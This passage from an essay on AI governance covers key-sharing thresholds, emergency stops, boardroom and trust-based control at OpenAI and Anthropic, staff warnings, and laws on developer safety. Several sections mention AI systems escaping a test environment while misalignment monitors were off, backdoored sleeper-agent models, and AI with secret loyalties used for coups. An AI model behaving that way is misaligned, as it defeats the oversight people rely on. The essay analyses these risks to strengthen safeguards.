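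The arrangement ran into trouble again two months later, when the pandemic kept most volunteers from traveling. Some sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony remotely. The staff produced nine months of signatures at once, instead of the usual three, to postpone the next meeting. This was a sensible response to a lockout that threatened everyone at the same time, but it meant that, for that ceremony, ICANN's staff held keys that normally belonged to the volunteers who check the staff's work.

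### Thresholds for AI systems

An AI developer could encrypt its stored model weights and require three of five people to unlock them. This would guard against one thief, one disloyal engineer or two lost shares. But the developer must decrypt the weights to run the model, so the threshold doesn't protect the running copies. Shamir's cheque-signing machine has the same weakness, but it holds the key only for a moment, while a popular model runs all day. The developer needs other protections for the running copies, such as limits on how much data can leave its machines.

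Like revocation, a threshold does nothing about a copy that someone has already taken. Refreshing the shares or replacing all five holders wouldn't help either.

A decision to release a model is easier to protect, because software can block the release until enough people have signed. A missing signer usually causes only a delay, so the developer can set a high threshold. On the earlier figures, requiring four of five signers would delay a release about 8% of the time but reduce the yearly chance of misuse to 0.003%, before allowing for causes that affect several signers at once.

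Causes of failure that affect every signer at once deserve most of the attention. Five executives who all read the same summary of the safety tests are in much the same position as Bybit's signers. If the summary is wrong, or the release software has the wrong version of the model, five signatures protect little more than one. At least one of the executives should therefore read the original results. Someone should also confirm that the model awaiting release is the one that passed the tests, by calculating a short code from the weights on two separate devices and comparing the results.

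An emergency stop should need only one person, as it does at the hypothetical developer. On the earlier figures, if any one of five people can order the stop, the chance that none is available is one in 100,000. If three of them are needed, the chance that fewer than three are available is about one in 117.

If any one holder can stop the model, there is a 23% chance each year that at least one holder is compromised and could halt it for no good reason. That could be serious if a hospital depended on the model, so the hospital would need a way to carry on without it. Restarting the model should take several people, because otherwise a single disloyal holder could immediately undo any stop a colleague ordered.

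Five people with the same stop button still depend on the button, which may not reach every machine. At least one holder should have another method, such as having staff at the data centre cut the power, and should practise using it.

The developer must also restrict who can change the holders or the threshold. If one administrator can replace three of the five holders, or edit the rule from "three of five" to "one of five", she controls the weights by herself. Adding or removing a holder should need at least as many approvals as using the key.

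## How the organisation holding the controls can change

The directors and executives of an AI company can rewrite its approval rules, stop applying them, or lose the power to apply them. An outsider might not notice any of these changes, because every password still works and every post is still filled.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company that made ChatGPT. The nonprofit's six directors had a duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote on the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat.

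On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). They gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

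On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing, finances or safety, and blamed a breakdown in communication.

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video company Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

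On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Microsoft soon received a non-voting seat on the board.

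The directors had used their formal power on Friday, but they couldn't make the company work without the man they had dismissed. The staff had several reasons to want him back. Many trusted him, and many thought the board had behaved badly. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

#### Two readings of the outcome

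Some people see the episode as a safeguard that failed the first time anyone used it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, staff and investors overruled a board that had good grounds for dismissing him.

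Others think the staff corrected a bad decision. The directors had offered the public no evidence and had no successor the staff would follow. OpenAI's new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that Altman's dismissal had followed a breakdown in trust and did not stem from concerns about product safety. It also found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it. Altman then rejoined the board.

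The review weakens the claim that commercial pressure defeated a safety decision. But it doesn't show that the board could have carried out such a decision, since the same staff and investor might have reacted the same way. The directors had less of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power than their legal documents suggested.

A board can prepare for this by finding a successor who has agreed to serve, gathering evidence it is willing to publish, and working out what its largest supplier would do. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret because, according to Toner, they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Their fear was reasonable, but secrecy also left them with no allies on the Friday evening after they fired him.

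### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a similar power to people outside the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, announced in 2023. Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, but this does not give them the power to veto those decisions.

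Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust now has the right to elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a new share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to choose the other three.

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do it, and those directors would then have to vote. That makes a hasty dismissal less likely than at OpenAI, but gives management more time to organise against one.

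#### A majority with an empty seat

The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but in early October it had filled only half of the occupied seats. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

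Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove the director in one of the four seats, and that the founders will probably control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If Head Topics is right, the committee could reject the Trust's candidates for that seat and leave the board split three to three.

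#### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected trustees to agree to most changes to the Trust. But it also created "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. In October, loops found no provision for overriding the Trust in the company's charter and inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration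 Statement* (2026) creates a class of employee shares that votes only on "certain limited matters", which is consistent with his reading.

There is a fair argument for some kind of override, because the trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms, so a Trust that went wrong could stay wrong for a long time. Anthropic also called the arrangement an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. But the people most likely to use an override are those the Trust is supposed to check. Publishing the exact majority required would let outsiders judge how easily those people could override the Trust.

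The Trust can also change when its members change. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, who left in 2024. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, has also joined. One of the five trustee posts was vacant when the company went public. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like Cuéllar and Bernanke may be better than a researcher at standing up to a chief executive, but they will depend more on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

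Nobody has publicly tested the Trust in a serious dispute with management. If its directors wanted to slow the company down, they would face some of the pressures that OpenAI's board faced, and some larger ones. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The company kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could pay the first year's bills during a pause, but a long pause would be much harder to afford.

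### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

A company can also weaken a safeguard openly and by the proper procedure. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed that promise in a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

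Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic made a similar argument in its new policy, saying that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. It also argued that no company could achieve some of the strongest protections alone, such as security against the most capable states. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

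The argument could be right. If five developers are equally advanced and one stops, the other four remain at the frontier, and the one that stopped loses whatever influence it had over them.

But competition was the main reason for wanting such a promise. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so a promise that applies only then barely constrains it. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Chris Painter of METR warned in the same Time article that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

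Anthropic had earlier narrowed its security standard to exclude some insiders, shortly before it had to meet that standard. These two changes are a reason to ask who else must agree before the company can drop a promise, though they don't prove that it will drop any promise that becomes expensive. The earlier policy required the board to consult the Trust about changes but did not give the trustees a veto. Anthropic could require their consent before weakening the policy, or publish a proposed change 90 days before it took effect. Either step would give someone outside management time to object without preventing a justified change.

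Anthropic's position seems to have lasted. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will not do so alone.

### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Directors and executives may keep a safeguard but ignore people who tell them it isn't working. A New York Times report of 29 September, republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to senior executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

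DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries the same report, adds that employees said the company introduced no extra security measures. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged "a need to move faster". The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages rather than relying only on the employees' memories.

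Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and most don't come true, but this one was unusually specific. The monitors for misaligned behaviour were indeed inactive in the tests that led to the breach. The executives could have checked the complaint by asking which monitors were running, without having to judge how dangerous the models were.

In a November article that NDTV carried, Reuters cited five people who said OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He gave the memo to some board members after an outsider had broken into the company's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak,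 which he disputed.

Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which it tests models. Staff often modified these tools without anyone checking whether the changes were safe. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled storage. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, after the breach.

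An executive responsible for a release date has a reason to find such warnings unconvincing. A company could also send them to someone who has no stake in the date and can delay the tests. That person should have to record a reason for rejecting a warning, which would help a later investigator tell a reasonable mistake from indifference.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research in their review of the breach.

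About a week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with outside auditors. Korbak said the company had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

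Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. If so, OpenAI had failed to revoke access she no longer needed, though that would not by itself justify reading the emails.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

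The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI suspected the researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, partly through disappearing messages. The investigation reportedly began after a September article revealed that a new model, Astra, used a design that made its reasoning less visible to people. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their messages. The three deny breaking any rules.

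Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, and managers may have been more willing to investigate them because they were outspoken. The public cannot tell what happened, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and disappearing messages leave little record. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this is evidence of OpenAI's reputation, not of what happened.

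Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking to outside evaluators. OpenAI needs to protect its designs, for the same reasons Google needed to protect its files from Linwei Ding. But an employee whose job is to help investigators must be able to share some information with them. A written list of what she may share would protect both her and the company, and an independent person could hear any dispute about whether she had gone beyond it.

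### A leader who no longer needs the staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could overturn a decision because the company couldn't run without them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this kind of dependence, letting a company's executives or a country's leaders seize power with very little help.

People who seize power illegally have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, who could refuse. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed. "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would make such refusals matter less. A leader could openly make these systems loyal to himself. Someone could also give them secret loyalties that persisted wherever customers or governments used them. And a small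 group might have sole access to the most capable systems, especially if AI did most of the research that produced the next ones.

An illegal plan is more likely to be exposed when it needs more people. If it needs 20, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 88%. If AI systems take over 15 of the jobs, leaving five people, the chance falls to 41%. Using many AI systems does not restore the lost protection, because copies of one model will tend to obey or refuse together.

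#### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that leaders have needed other people's help, but this doesn't mean that people usually refuse to give it. Many have helped dictators willingly or out of fear, so the need for human help, which AI might remove, was never a complete protection. Staff also don't always side with the people who are supposed to check a leader. At OpenAI, their threat to leave defeated the board's attempt to remove Altman. If AI had been doing their work, the board might have won, provided the board rather than Altman controlled the AI.

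It is a forecast that AI could replace so many people. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. But engineers who no longer write code may still decide what to build, and they can refuse to build it. Replacing soldiers would also require large numbers of capable machines, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Davidson and colleagues reply that some routes to power need less force. For instance, an elected leader could gradually weaken courts and elections.

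Two cases provide some evidence about secret loyalties. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A loyalty that guided a model sensibly through thousands of unfamiliar situations would be much more complicated than this single trigger and response. The unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt were an easier way than training to alter a popular chatbot's answers, but users soon noticed.

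Current models may also be too unreliable to trust with a coup. A plotter would have to rely on them to keep the plot secret, and OpenAI couldn't even keep its agents inside a test. This protection could disappear as developers learn to make models more obedient. Rival companies and governments would also have powerful AI to resist with, unless one group's AI was far ahead.

I would not put a number on the risk, and neither the history of coups nor current models provide one. But the argument identifies an easily overlooked weakness in most safeguards against insiders, which are designed on the assumption that the people running the company want them to work.

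#### Proposed checks on leaders

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, whoever asks. Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties, and developers should share powerful capabilities with several parties instead of reserving them for a few executives. Governments could buy AI from more than one supplier, so that one company's secret instructions would not reach every department.

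Some of these checks depend on who controls the unrestricted versions of a model. Researchers use versions without the usual refusals for testing, and an executive could use one to get around the trained behaviour. A developer could require two people from different parts of the company to approve each use, and keep the records where the chief executive can't alter them. These measures would not help if the chief executive could replace both people the next day, so an outside body needs to see the records and be able to act on them.

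### What laws and voluntary agreements require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety practices of companies that build the most advanced models. The European Union has a code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI. In September 2026, six American companies signed an accord at the White House.

| Measure | What it asks for | Is it binding? | Who can change it |
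|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, including internal use and the security of unreleased weights; regular risk reports to the state | Yes, since January 2026 | California's legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same rules on internal use | Yes, from January 2027 | New York's legislature; a state regulator can add rules |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan | Yes; audits begin in January 2028 | Illinois' legislature |
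| EU code of practice | Protection against insiders, clear responsibility for risks, outside evaluation | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act | The European Commission can update it |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | The companies and the White House |

The US Congress could also override all three state laws.

The state laws make companies describe their safety practices but do not set a minimum standard for them. According to Transformer, one adviser in California's emergency services office reviews the companies' reports on internal use, and the state keeps those reports private. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies objected. One legal expert quoted by Transformer thought none of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

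SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons in February, so a rule like this would not have preserved the promise to pause. The Illinois audits have a related weakness, because an auditor who checks a company against its own plan will find fewer failures if the company first makes the plan less demanding. The audits could still catch a company that kept an impressive plan but ignored it, which would have helped anyone relying on OpenAI's account of its monitoring.

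The EU code is more specific about insiders. Signatories agree, for example, to run background checks on people who could obtain unreleased model weights. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show by other means that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The Commission has been able to enforce those requirements with fines since August 2026.

The White House accord covers more of the problems in this section than the state laws do, because a board committee and an outside auditor could both learn that executives were ignoring a safeguard. But NDTV describes the accord as a voluntary code, and the Associated Press reported that the companies would largely police themselves. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would be breaking a public promise but not the law.

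California and the EU also protect some employees who report dangers. SB 53 covers staff responsible for managing the most serious risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal way to report problems. These staff can also report to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Signatories to the EU code commit not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the competent authorities. Neither provision mentions private research groups such as METR, so these rules would probably not have protected the conversations that Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over.
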